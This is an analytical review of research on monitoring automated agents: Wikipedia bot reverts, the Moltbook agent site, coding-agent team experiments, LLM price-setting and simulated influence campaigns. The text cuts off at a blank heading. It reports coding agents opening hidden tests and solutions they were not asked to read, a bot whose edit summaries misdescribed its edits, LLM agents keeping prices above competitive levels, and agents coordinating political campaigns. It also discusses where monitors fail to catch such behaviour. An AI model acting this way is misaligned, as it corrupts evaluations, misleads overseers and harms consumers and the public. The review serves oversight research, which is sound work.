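In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) collected 561,936 reverts between bots on articles in seven languages, up to the end of 2016. They read individual edits, discussions and the requests to approve each bot. They then classified the rest using more than 60 patterns in the bots' edit summaries, and checked random samples.

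One supposed fight concerned the page "Japan-United States relations", which only redirects readers to the main article:

1. In July 2008, an editor gave the main article a title with a longer dash. The old title now redirected to the new one.
2. In February 2009, another editor added spaces around the dash. A bot called Xqbot updated the redirect.
3. Seven months later, a third editor removed the spaces. A bot called DarknessBot updated the redirect again, which restored the version from before Xqbot's edit.

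The log records the last step as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, but both bots were running the same code to do the same job, and only the human editors had disagreed. The same title change led to 24 other reverts within a few minutes, so an analyst looking only at timing would have seen what looked like a burst of conflict.

Maintenance of redirects and language links accounted for 95.8% of the reverts between bots. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same article. Tsvetkova and colleagues probably saw this as fighting because they combined each pair's reverts across all articles. If one bot reverts another on one page and the second reverts the first on a different page, the combined record looks like an exchange even though neither bot responded to the other.

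Geiger and Halfaker estimate that at most 4% of the reverts were real conflicts, and probably about 0.5%. Some of these looked much like the harmless cases:

| Pattern in the log | Harmless case | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts spread over months or years | Xqbot and DarknessBot keep redirects up to date | Mathbot and FrescoBot repeatedly change the format of the same links from 2010 to 2012 |
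| Many reverts in a short time | Addbot removes obsolete language links in 146,614 reverts over 20 days | AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II revert each other 396 times because of a bug |

More detailed counts help somewhat. Mathbot and FrescoBot reverted each other 41 times, and AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II did so 41 times on a single page in four days. Geiger and Halfaker therefore selected reverts that came within 180 days and where the same two bots had more than one revert on the same page. This left 30,642 reverts, of which 3,007 (about 10%) were possible conflicts, compared with 3.5% of all reverts. The rule is useful for choosing which reverts to read, but most of those it selects are still routine.

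The log also changed too much for an old baseline to stay useful. Bot reverts on English articles rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, when language links moved to a central database, and fell to 13,245 in 2016. An alarm based on the 2010 level would have gone off during an approved clean-up. The median time before a revert grew from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016.

Geiger and Halfaker are longtime Wikipedia contributors, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site, so they had some interest in defending it, but they published their code and data for others to check. Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves written that the conflict had probably ended once the links moved. A later account, HackerNoon's *The Role of Bots in Enhancing Wikipedia's Cooperation and Stability*, also says that long exchanges of reverts mostly were routine maintenance or reflected disputes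 between the bots' owners.

Geiger and Halfaker counted 54,946 reverts between bots on one Wikipedia page where bots report suspected vandals. One bot adds a report, and another removes it once an administrator has dealt with it. Each removal undoes an edit, but it is a routine part of the process and not a sign of conflict. AI agents that share a task list could easily produce the same misleading pattern.

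An agent's description of its own work may not show what it actually did. While Cyberbot II was deleting references because of its bug, it still described its edits as rescuing sources in its edit summaries. The rapid exchange of reverts was a better sign of trouble than the summaries, but identifying the bot at fault required comparing the page before and after each edit.

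## Language-model agents observed in the open

Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026, offers the largest public record of language-model agents interacting. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days, when more than 120,000 agents posted. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki et al., 2026) reports that Meta later acquired the site.

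People set up these agents and can at any time tell them what to write. A burst of posts on Moltbook may therefore come from the agents, their owners or the site, and researchers have tried to identify the source from the timing of the posts.

### The scheduled check-in

The agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on the owner's computer. Its timer, called the heartbeat, drives most routine visits to Moltbook:

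1. The timer wakes the agent.
2. If enough time has passed since the last visit, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server.
3. The agent works through the checklist, which tells it to look at the feed and perhaps comment or post.
4. The agent records the time of the visit and goes idle.

On 5 February, the site cut the interval between visits from the original four hours to 30 minutes. An agent can also act between visits if its owner instructs it or another agent mentions it.

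### A person or a script?

An early analysis of Moltbook's first two weeks used the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts to look for human prompting. It assumed that an agent on a timer would post regularly, and that an owner who repeatedly intervened would make the timing irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found irregular timing, but took it as a sign of automation.

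| | Irregular timing as a sign of people | Irregular timing as a sign of scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9,838 with at least five posts | The 100 busiest that were still active after 40 days |
| Events | Posts | Posts and comments |
| Gaps under one second | Discarded | Kept (26% of all gaps) |
| Irregular if | CoV is above 1 | CoV is 0.7 or more |
| Share irregular | 54.8% | 99% |

Both results can be correct, because they describe different agents and different events. The early analysis also excluded gaps under a second as presumed duplicate submissions. Those gaps are the best evidence of a script, since no one can write two posts by hand within a second.

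A high CoV fits either explanation, because the timer controls when an agent visits but not whether it posts. If an agent visits on a perfect schedule and posts on a random quarter of its visits, the CoV of the gaps between its posts is about 0.87. The early analysis took a CoV below 0.5 to mean that an agent was autonomous, but to score that low, this agent would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits.

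The schedule change on 5 February can also make an autonomous agent look human-influenced. Suppose an agent posts on every visit without human intervention, spending two days on the four-hour schedule and two days on the 30-minute one. Its CoV would be about 1.24, so the early analysis would count it as human-influenced. The agents that analysis labelled autonomous made a median of 11.3 posts a day, nearly twice what a four-hour schedule allows at one post per visit.

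Short records cause errors in the other direction, making agents look more regular than they are. Five posts give only four gaps, and the CoV of four gaps cannot exceed 2, so an agent with five posts could never enter the "very irregular" category. An agent that posted five times at random moments would have a 13–20% chance of a CoV below 0.5, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. The early analysis labelled 15.3% of agents autonomous. Many of these agents had longer records, so chance may not explain the whole figure, but the correction for short sequences described earlier would have made the figure easier to interpret.

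Zerhoudi and colleagues' interpretation is better supported for the agents they studied, but those agents are far from typical. The busiest accounts on any site are likely to be scripts. One of the 100 made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, so it alone supplied at least a fifth of all the gaps under a second. The researchers also showed that the gaps from all 100 agents, taken together, did not fit a random process with a steady rate. The combined gaps would not fit even if every agent acted at random, because agents work at different speeds, and mixing fast and slow agents produces too many very short and very long gaps.

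A person can also direct automated activity. If an owner tells an agent to reply to 500 posts, the log will show a burst of very short gaps after a long silence, a pattern with signs of both human influence and automation. OpenClaw receives the owner's messages and runs the timer, so a record of what triggered the agent each time would distinguish the owner's prompts from scheduled activity much better than CoV.

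### The shutdown

The early analysis had no list of agents known to be autonomous, so its main check on the CoV labels used a shutdown that followed a security breach on 31 January. Moltbook reset every agent's access key, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. If the labels reflected a real difference between agents, the two kinds should have come back at different times.

The analysis gives two incompatible explanations of what happened. One is that human-influenced agents returned first, based on the irregular timing of 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours. The other is that scheduled agents resumed before people re-engaged, based on a rise in the share of regular accounts from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. Both explanations appear in the expanded version, which covers fourteen days instead of ten. The two figures could both be right,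 since they cover different periods. The second explanation also conflicts with the key reset, because scheduled agents needed their owners' help too.

The shutdown itself may have produced the first result. If an agent posted every four hours for two days, lost access for 44 hours, and then posted every four hours for two more days, the one long gap would raise its CoV to about 1.4. The published method removes gaps under a second but not the gap caused by the shutdown, so it would label this agent human-influenced. Accounts that posted soon after the restart had often been active before it, so many would have had such a gap.

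The analysis also gives the shutdown's length as 44 hours, but its start and end times, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports no comments on 1 February but 7,899 posts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline. Hou and Ji (2026) downloaded the data for *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* on the morning of 2 February. The site probably came back that day, in which case the analysis's "first six hours" began about a day after the site returned. The shutdown therefore provides little support for using CoV to identify human prompting.

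### Four accounts and a flood of comments

A clearer case of manipulation came on 5 February. According to the early analysis, four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of all comments in its dataset up to then, and almost all on that day. There were 877 posts on which at least two of the four commented. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and about three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. The analysis concluded that one person controlled all four.

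Counting comments would have been enough to expose the four accounts, which averaged about 29,500 comments each that day, or one every three seconds. Moltbook's instructions had set a limit of 100 comments a day since 31 January, and an alarm at that level would have gone off within about five minutes. An alarm with a much higher threshold would also have worked. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* that 99% of accounts in their data had written no more than 275 comments in total.

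Unlike counts alone, the short gaps give an operator a reason to treat the four accounts as a group. Grouping accounts this way could help find accomplices that comment too slowly to stand out. A farm of 1,000 accounts, each writing 30 comments a day, would stay below the limit while together producing as many comments as one of these accounts did. An operator would need the co-action methods used against bot accounts to find such a farm.

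But a 12-second gap is weak evidence that one person controlled the accounts. The four accounts mostly commented on new posts with few votes. Two unrelated scripts that work through the newest posts at that speed will often reach the same post within seconds of each other. The text of the comments did not settle the question, because comments from different accounts were about as similar as comments from the same account. That could mean several operators or one operator who deliberately varied the prompts. A better test would compare the four with other fast commenters after shuffling which of the newest posts each one chose.

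The 32% figure is also uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that comments peaked at 2.2 million in a single day between 4 and 6 February. If the peak was on 5 February, the four accounts wrote only about 5% of that day's comments. Price and colleagues, who could retrieve at most 100 comments per post, recorded a median of 22,972 comments a day in the same period. With differences this large, an analyst can't safely compare motif counts or reachability across these datasets.

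### Coordinated episodes

In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for groups of agents acting together. They defined a coordinated episode as at least five different agents commenting or voting on the same post or comment within ten minutes, and merged overlapping episodes. This definition doesn't require the same accounts to act together repeatedly, as the method Facebook used against fake likes did. In 30 days of data, they found 5,479 episodes on posts, involving 8.8 agents on average and lasting about four minutes.

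Independent agents could easily produce such episodes. Suppose 10,000 agents each check the site every 30 minutes. About 3,300 of them will visit in any ten-minute period, so a new post qualifies if one in 670 of those visitors comments on it. Fast replies are normal on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, among posts that received any comments, the median wait for the first was 55 seconds.

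The episodes seem to consist only of comments, although their definition mentions votes. Price and colleagues explain that Moltbook's public data show the number of votes but not who cast them. MoltGraph contains 158,924 engagement events, almost exactly the sum of its 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments, so the events appear not to include votes.

Posts with an episode received 506% more engagement in their first five days than similar posts without one, or about six times as much. Much of this difference comes from the definition rather than from any effect of coordination, because a post must attract at least five agents to count as coordinated, while a comparison post may have no comments at all.

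By a rough calculation, selection alone could give posts with episodes over 700% more comments than other posts, even if nobody commented after an episode ended. If every episode was on a different post and each participant commented once, the episodes would account for about 48,000 comments, or 8.8 per post. The remaining 53,000 or so would be spread over 52,000 other posts, or about 1.0 each. The researchers matched posts by community and time of creation, which doesn't remove this problem. A fairer comparison would count only the comments made after an episode, and compare them with later comments on posts that had received just as many comments more slowly.

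Mukherjee and colleagues also report that coordinated posts appeared 243% more often in snapshots of the site's feeds. They took only 31 snapshots, about ten hours apart on average. Feeds often favour posts that are already popular, so this figure may reflect popularity more than coordination. The researchers describe both figures as associations, not effects.

The number of episodes changes strangely when the definition changes:

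| Agents required | Episodes with a 5-minute window | Episodes with a 10-minute window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,485 | 5,010 |
| 5 | 3,040 | 5,479 |
| 7 | 3,211 | 2,058 |

A stricter rule should reduce the number of posts that qualify, and a longer window should increase it. Episode counts can break this pattern, because a longer window can join two episodes on one post and a stricter threshold can split a long episode in two. But the paper also reports matching 5,479 coordinated posts, the same figure it gives for episodes, which suggests one episode per post. If so, merging and splitting could explain very little, and the rise from 3,040 to 3,211 under a stricter rule would suggest an error or an unexplained difference between runs.

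More than half of the coordinated posts may be unrelated to manipulation. Moltbook's creator had 2,328 linked agents, some of which were used for maintenance and testing. When Mukherjee and colleagues excluded activity linked to the system, the number of matched posts fell from 5,479 to 2,375, and the difference in engagement fell from 506% to 365%.

The dataset also contains labels for training detectors. A post or comment gets a positive label if Moltbook marked it as spam and several agents engaged with it within a short time. An agent gets a positive label if it repeatedly takes part in such bursts. Mukherjee and colleagues call these labels weak because Moltbook's spam marks can be late or wrong and nobody checked the labels by hand. Agents without a label may still have taken part in coordinated spam. A detector that scored well on this data might only have learned to reproduce the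 spam filter and the five-agent rule.

### One checklist for thousands of agents

Agents that follow the same instructions can change their behaviour together without influencing one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to find the dates of six changes, then compared activity before and after each change.

| Date in 2026 | Change to the instructions | What happened next |
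|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | Actions on the first day fell from 33 to 4 per new agent |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
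| 25 February | A puzzle before posts become visible; looser rules on following | Posts per day rose from 12,176 to 31,629 |
| About 1 March | New checklist, which discourages posting just because time has passed | Posts per day fell from 33,868 to 17,616 |

After 25 February, the share of posts about cryptocurrency in the main community rose from 15% to 53%. To an analyst who hadn't seen the instruction files, this surge would look much like contagion between agents. A self-exciting model could also misclassify it as contagion.

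The shape of a surge may help distinguish a shared update from contagion. When the site changed its checklist on 5 February, agents would have picked up the new version at their next visit. If their visits were evenly spread over the four-hour cycle, about the same number would have switched every minute until all had the new version. Contagion usually starts slowly and speeds up as more agents pass it on. An analyst could also look for agents that changed without a time-respecting path connecting them to the agents that changed first, but this requires a record of what each agent read.

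Zerhoudi and colleagues' before-and-after comparisons don't prove that the instructions caused every change, because no group of agents kept the old instructions and the site was growing and attracting spammers at the same time. After the cryptocurrency ban, for example, cryptocurrency posts fell by 83%, but their share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Total posts there must therefore have fallen by about 80%, so most of the drop was part of a general decline that began after a huge surge on 11 and 12 February. Two rules changed at once on 25 February, and either could have caused the increase in posts.

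The limits on new agents provide stronger evidence. Their comments and other actions dropped sharply, while their posts hardly changed, from 3.8 to 3.6 on the first day. The limit of three posts was close to what they already made, but the limit of 20 comments was far below their previous activity. A general loss of interest would probably have reduced posts as well as comments.

An operator can avoid much of this confusion by keeping a dated record of every model update and every version of the shared instructions, and treating each change as an outside event. When a surge begins, checking this record takes a few minutes and may make it unnecessary to search for the first infected agent.

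### Viral stories and short threads

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a crustacean-themed religion and declared hostility to humans. The early analysis traced each of six such themes to the first post or comment that used certain keywords. None of these posts or comments came from an account it had labelled autonomous, and it concluded that people had started most of the themes.

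People may well have done so, but this result is weak evidence for it. Only four of the six first authors had posted enough to be labelled. Since 15.3% of labelled accounts were autonomous, four accounts chosen at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. The first account to use a keyword also may not have started the story, because other agents could have picked up the same idea from the news or their training.

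The stories showed little sign of spreading between agents through replies, since on average 91% of the matching content was in new posts. Long exchanges are rare on the site generally. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. Only 3.3% of links between agents went both ways.

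The direction of links matters when tracing influence on Moltbook. Most of these studies draw a link from the commenter to the post's author. But influence is more likely to travel from the author to the commenter, because the commenter has probably seen the post, while the author may never come back to read the comment. Time-respecting paths that follow these links would therefore mostly run in the wrong direction. Many agents also read posts without responding, and the public log doesn't record those reads.

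Mukherjee and colleagues report that other agents commented on the same post after 99.75% of the comments by an agent called apex-cognition, on average about 11 minutes later. They present this as one sign of chain reactions and describe such comments as triggers. However, any comment on a busy post will soon be followed by others, whether or not anyone reads it. To show triggering, the researchers would need to compare the rate of commenting just after these comments with the rate at other times on equally busy posts.

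None of these Moltbook studies documents collusion or a harmful cascade among agents acting without human direction. The flood on 5 February is the best-documented manipulation, and one or more people probably ran it.

### Network shape without time

Hou and Ji studied the structure of the network rather than its timing. They linked 17,417 agents by their replies and compared the result with randomly rewired networks in which each agent kept the same number of incoming and outgoing links. In a sample of 5,000 agents, nearly every pattern connecting three agents was rarer than in the rewired networks. Closed triangles were among these rarer patterns, which would be surprising if the population contained many small colluding groups.

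But Hou and Ji also found more clustering in the full network than in the rewired ones. They measured clustering as three times the number of triangles divided by the number of connected triples. Rewiring keeps the number of connected triples roughly the same, so higher clustering should mean more triangles, not fewer. The sample may explain the difference, because leaving out a few very active agents can remove a large share of the triangles. The result is too uncertain to serve as a baseline for normal behaviour. It also doesn't account for the order of replies, so it provides no evidence about temporal motifs.

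Clustering also depends on how researchers draw the links. Ting and colleagues found clustering of 0.11 in a small sample of 3,050 posts, compared with 0.61 in MoltGraph's network of coordinated agents. But that network links every pair of agents in an episode, so a single episode with nine agents creates 84 triangles even if none of them ever replied to another.

Sodano and colleagues tested how easily the network breaks into disconnected groups. They linked 39,924 accounts by their comments, removed some, and measured the largest group that remained connected.

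| Accounts removed | Chosen at random | Received comments from the most accounts | Commented on the most accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

They conclude that the network is fragile because it depends on a small number of active agents. The result in the last column is not very surprising, because removing the top fifth of commenters removes most of the links almost by definition. Every link begins with a comment, and half of all accounts had written at most one, while one account had written 120,969. An operator could find nearly the same accounts by counting comments. Losing the links might be desirable, since many of these accounts were probably spammers and removing them would also limit how far a malicious instruction could spread.

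### Trust links among 626 agents

Pilot Protocol is a network that lets agents exchange encrypted messages. Timing and network structure should be most useful for monitoring systems like this, where outsiders can't read the content. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) studies 626 of the network's agents, most of them running on OpenClaw. Two agents must agree to trust each other before they can communicate, and the study maps these agreements.

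After removing links from agents to themselves, Calin found 1,567 trust links. The largest connected group contained 412 agents, and clustering was 47 times as high as in a random network of the same size and density. Agents with neighbouring addresses often trusted each other. Because the network assigns addresses in order, Calin infers that agents tend to trust others that joined at about the same time. Calin also argues that this society formed without human design.

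A simple setup script could produce much the same pattern. If an owner starts six agents one after another and gives each a list of all six addresses to trust, the agents will have neighbouring addresses and 15 links forming 20 triangles, and each will trust itself. In the real network, 401 of the 626 agents trusted themselves, and Calin mentions such scripts as one possible reason. The study has no record of who owned each agent, so it can't rule this out. Calin also designed the protocol and has an interest in presenting its users as independent.

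The data come from a single snapshot on 11 February and don't include the times when links formed or messages passed. Registration order is a poor substitute, because two agents that joined a minute apart may have agreed to trust each other days later. Without these times, an analyst can't use any of the temporal measures. The protocol exposes the sender, receiver, size and timing of messages at the network level, so its operators could collect the missing data without breaking the encryption.

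## Laboratory experiments with agent teams

In a laboratory, researchers decide what each agent knows and whom it can contact, record what it does, and repeat the run many times. They also know whether the team succeeded and which agent sent each message, whereas on Moltbook they had to guess who or what was behind each post. If timing and network structure can reveal a team's failure at all, this should be easiest to show in laboratory experiments.

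### A full record of coding teams

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded 1,902 runs in which teams of up to sixteen agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote small Python programs. They represented each run as a temporal network with agents and files as nodes. Messages are links between two agents, writes are links from an agent to a file, and reads are links from a file to an agent. Time-respecting paths can therefore run through shared files as well as messages.

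The experiments used two main kinds of task. In the distributed task, the agents held different parts of a specification and had to piece it together. In the chained task, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a calculation, and the team had to make the steps fit together. A fixed set of tests then checked whether the program worked.

On the distributed task, larger teams sent many more messages, but each pair of agents exchanged fewer:

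| Agents | Messages per run | Possible sender–receiver pairs | Messages per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.1 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 28.5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 71.3 | 56 | 1.3 |

Much of the growth came from an early round of introductions. In one batch of runs, about 90% of the pairs that ever communicated had done so within the first fifth of the time between the run's first and last messages. In another batch, eight-agent teams took about three-fifths of that time to reach 90%. An alarm for unexpected new links would therefore go off early in most healthy runs.

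The number of messages stopped growing in the largest teams. On a chain of sixteen steps, teams of four, eight and sixteen agents sent an average of 21.4, 47.0 and 46.8 messages. From eight to sixteen agents, messages to a single named agent fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run, while broadcasts to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0. Twelve of the 20 sixteen-agent teams used only broadcasts. If a log splits each broadcast into one event per receiver, the number of events rises from about 121 with eight agents to 522 with sixteen, although the larger teams sent no more messages.

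The shape of the network depended on the task. In teams of eight, the average agent had repeated contact with 5.5 others on the distributed task but only 3.0 on the chained one. An operator who learned what a normal network looks like from one task would misjudge networks from the other.

In some teams, one agent's instructions named it as coordinator, but none of these agents became a hub. Destefanis and Aste looked for links that carried a disproportionate share of an agent's messages. In teams of eight agents, they found none among 1,170 links on the distributed task and two among 1,077 on the chained task. Naming a coordinator didn't reliably improve success either.

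The distributed task had only four parts, so in many eight-agent teams four agents started with no part of the specification. These four sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. An operator who chose which agents to watch by counting the messages they sent would mostly pick agents that started without any of the specification.

### The rounding failure

One task split an invoice calculation into eight steps. Teams of two and four agents passed the tests in nine out of ten runs, but teams of eight failed all ten.

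Every failure occurred where step seven handed its result to step eight, the last step. The specification told the agent writing step seven to pass on the tax without rounding it, and the agent writing step eight to round every figure once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent wrote both steps and could reconcile the two instructions, but in the eight-agent teams each instruction went to a different agent. The agents discussed rounding in all ten runs without agreeing on how to do it.

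Destefanis and Aste say the network shows the structural condition behind this failure, which is that the faulty boundary lay between two owners. That helps explain the failure afterwards, but it would have been a poor warning. Eight steps with eight owners have seven such boundaries, and six of them caused no failure. The operator also knows where the boundaries are from the work assignments, before any agent sends a message. On the sixteen-step chain, teams of sixteen had fifteen boundaries between owners and passed all 20 runs. An alarm that went off whenever every step had a different owner would have correctly flagged the ten invoice runs but also raised false alarms on these 20.

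The amount of activity would not have been a much better indicator. The eight-agent teams sent more messages than the four-agent teams, but larger teams usually do. Across runs, failure tended to go with more messages and writes, and success with more reads, but these associations explained only about a tenth of the variation. They may also have arisen because teams already in trouble had more to discuss.

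Destefanis and Aste acknowledge that they diagnosed the rounding problem from the specification and the transcripts. They suggest that the round of introductions might give early warning of failing runs, but leave testing this to future work. A reviewer could still use the boundaries to decide which agents' conversations to read first. Running the last two steps together on one invoice with a known total would probably have caught the error more easily.

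### The same team, measured twice

Destefanis and Aste ran the teams that had no coordinator in two batches, with the same instructions and model. The batches' dates overlapped, so a change in the model over time is unlikely to explain any differences between them.

The batches agreed closely on the chained task. Assuming the number of messages grows as a power of team size, the exponent was 1.92 in one batch and 1.93 in the other. On the distributed task, it was 1.76 in one and 2.44 in the other, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Going from two agents to eight multiplies the number of messages by about 11 with the lower exponent and 29 with the higher one. The number of messages differed significantly between batches in 13 of 27 configurations. The most extreme configuration averaged 31.4 messages per run in one batch and 2.0 in the other.

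This is a serious problem for any alarm that depends on a baseline. An operator who set a control chart's limits from the quiet batch would probably get false alarms throughout the busy one. Pooling the batches would prevent many of these, but would make the limits so wide that a real change could go unnoticed. The operator also can't tell from two batches how much a third might differ. An operator needs baseline runs from several sessions for loosely structured work, but may need far fewer for a fixed chain of steps.

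### Agents that looked for the answers

The researchers had left the hidden tests and a reference solution in nearby folders. According to the record of file reads, agents opened the tests in 234 runs and the solution in 77, although no prompt told them to look for either. The researchers had not expected this unwanted behaviour.

Destefanis and Aste then repeated part of the experiment in 244 sealed runs, with placeholders instead of the real files. In 80% of these runs an agent opened the placeholder for the test file, and in 66% an agent opened the placeholder for another agent's instructions.

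Including files in the log made this behaviour easy to find. The team in the message table above made 3.3 file reads per run with four agents and 38.8 with eight, and only about 15 of those 38.8 were of files in its own workspace. An operator could also notice this without a network measure, by using a rule that flags any read outside the workspace. Both approaches would miss files that agents opened through the command line, which left no link in the network.

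The sealed runs also confirmed how much the choice of channel affects a message log. Requiring teams to coordinate through files cut messages from 119 to 21 per run on one version of the distributed task. An operator who saw only the message log might conclude that the teams had almost stopped working together.

### Fewer checks, and who feels responsible

In the sepsis teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, often no agent was responsible for checking and fixing the finished program. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

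To measure it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript. The model recorded whether any agent had run the whole program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix that. It also recorded when an agent said the problem was someone else's to fix or argued that it didn't need fixing. The model had to support each finding with a quotation. It also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its findings.

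Together these behaviours explained 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents, but tests, the easiest of the three to log, explained much less:

| Behaviours taken into account | Remaining gap in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and noticing | 16.8 points |
| Testing, noticing and fixing | 3.9 points |

A count of test runs would therefore account for about a quarter of the gap, though the share given to each behaviour depends on the order in which the analyst adds them. Attempts to fix the program mattered more. A log of commands and file edits might show such an attempt as a test, an edit and another test, but an agent trying to cut costs, the task's competing goal, would leave the same sequence. The analyst would have to read the edit or the agent's comments to tell the two apart.

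Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways to improve the team. The gains below are averages across five models.

| Change | Gain over the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Give one coder responsibility for safety | 26 points | 76% |
| Have the manager write a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Do both | 32 points | 62% |
| Add a group chat | 13 points, not statistically significant | 74% |

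The safety document helped without making agents test more, perhaps by making each coder more cautious. An operator who judged safety by counting tests would miss this improvement.

The coder responsible for safety made a difference, unlike Destefanis and Aste's coordinator, probably because this coder had a specific duty to make the whole system safe and permission to change any file. The coordinator had little more than a title. A specific duty is also easy to monitor, since the operator can check whether that coder ran the finished program on real data before the team delivered it.

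Counting checks may not work as well on other tasks. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, a result that was not statistically significant. Agents in ordinary teams noticed harm in about 7% of these runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. The researchers also point out that they assigned the team designs at random but not the behaviours, so the regression doesn't prove that fewer checks caused the harm.

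### Language models that set prices

Tacit collusion is easier to identify in pricing experiments than in real markets, because the researchers know every seller's costs and control what it can see. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, but could not send messages.

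The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions, but they were higher under the first, with total profits close to those of a monopolist. In a 2026 version of the paper, the researchers report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2.

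After a competitor cut its price by one dollar, an agent's price in the next period was about ten cents lower under the profit-focused instructions, compared with two cents lower under the other instructions. Agents also tended to stay near their own previous price, so the response faded over several periods. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with punishing price cuts. But competitors that aren't colluding also match price cuts, and for anyone who knew the costs, the high prices were already a clearer warning sign.

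The agents' private notes gave better evidence of why prices stayed high. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, so a keyword search would have found little. But when the researchers replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent's price rose by an average of about 5% of the monopoly markup. This shows that such plans can affect prices, which the researchers could not have learned from a log of prices alone. A marketplace operator could seldom read sellers' plans, let alone replace them.

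Later work suggests that these high prices can be fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient language-model agents raised prices by 22% with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and only 3% with five. Prices stayed near the competitive level when the language-model agents competed with agents using Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method. However, Fish and colleagues found that their results held when firms used different pricing agents, so a mix of agents does not guarantee competition.

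Small choices in how a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where sellers offer identical products and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that chose a price every period and saw the full history of their rival's prices could keep prices high. Agents that revised their strategy every 25 periods, using a summary of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other.

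Pairing agents with different setups could produce a pattern the researchers call anchor-and-harvest. One agent sets a high price and the other learns to charge slightly less. The first then either lowers its price briefly to win back customers or returns to the maximum price. An analyst who looked only at the order of price changes would see repeated undercutting, which usually suggests competition, even though both prices can stay well above cost.

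Sellers can also keep prices high without watching each other. Bichler and colleagues found that two copies of UCB, a standard learning rule, stayed close to the maximum price although each learned only from its own profit. A search for sellers that follow one another could miss such a market. The researchers avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. They argue that auditors need to examine how firms deploy their agents as well as the models and prompts.

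Language-model agents can also divide up a market, which removes links between competitors instead of creating them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports this behavior in agents that decided how much of several goods to sell.

### Simulated influence campaigns

Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network of 50 agents. Some had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, while the rest acted as ordinary users, half of whom shared the campaign's views. In one version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they also met privately every five rounds to plan.

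| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible links within the group that existed | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Share of links that went both ways | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39–0.41 |
| Similarity in which posts they re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of their posts' text | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |

The campaign's network tightened about as much when agents knew who their teammates were as when they planned together. A platform therefore can't assume that a tightly linked group has a private planning channel.

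It is less clear whether the network would help anyone find the campaign, because text similarity also separated campaign agents from ordinary users, even when the agents knew only their goal. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two groups, because the ordinary users included two opposing political camps, which would naturally interact less and write less alike. A fairer comparison would use only ordinary supporters of the candidate.

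Orlando and colleagues also calculated these measures for a group they had created, whereas a detector would have to find the group first. In this simulation, a simple search for the first accounts to use the campaign's hashtag would probably have been enough, because only the campaign agents knew it at the start. The simulated platform had no moderators, so the agents had no need to hide. Real campaigns have a reason to vary their wording and avoid obvious links, which would make both content and network structure less reliable for detection.

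### A test for coordination beyond chance

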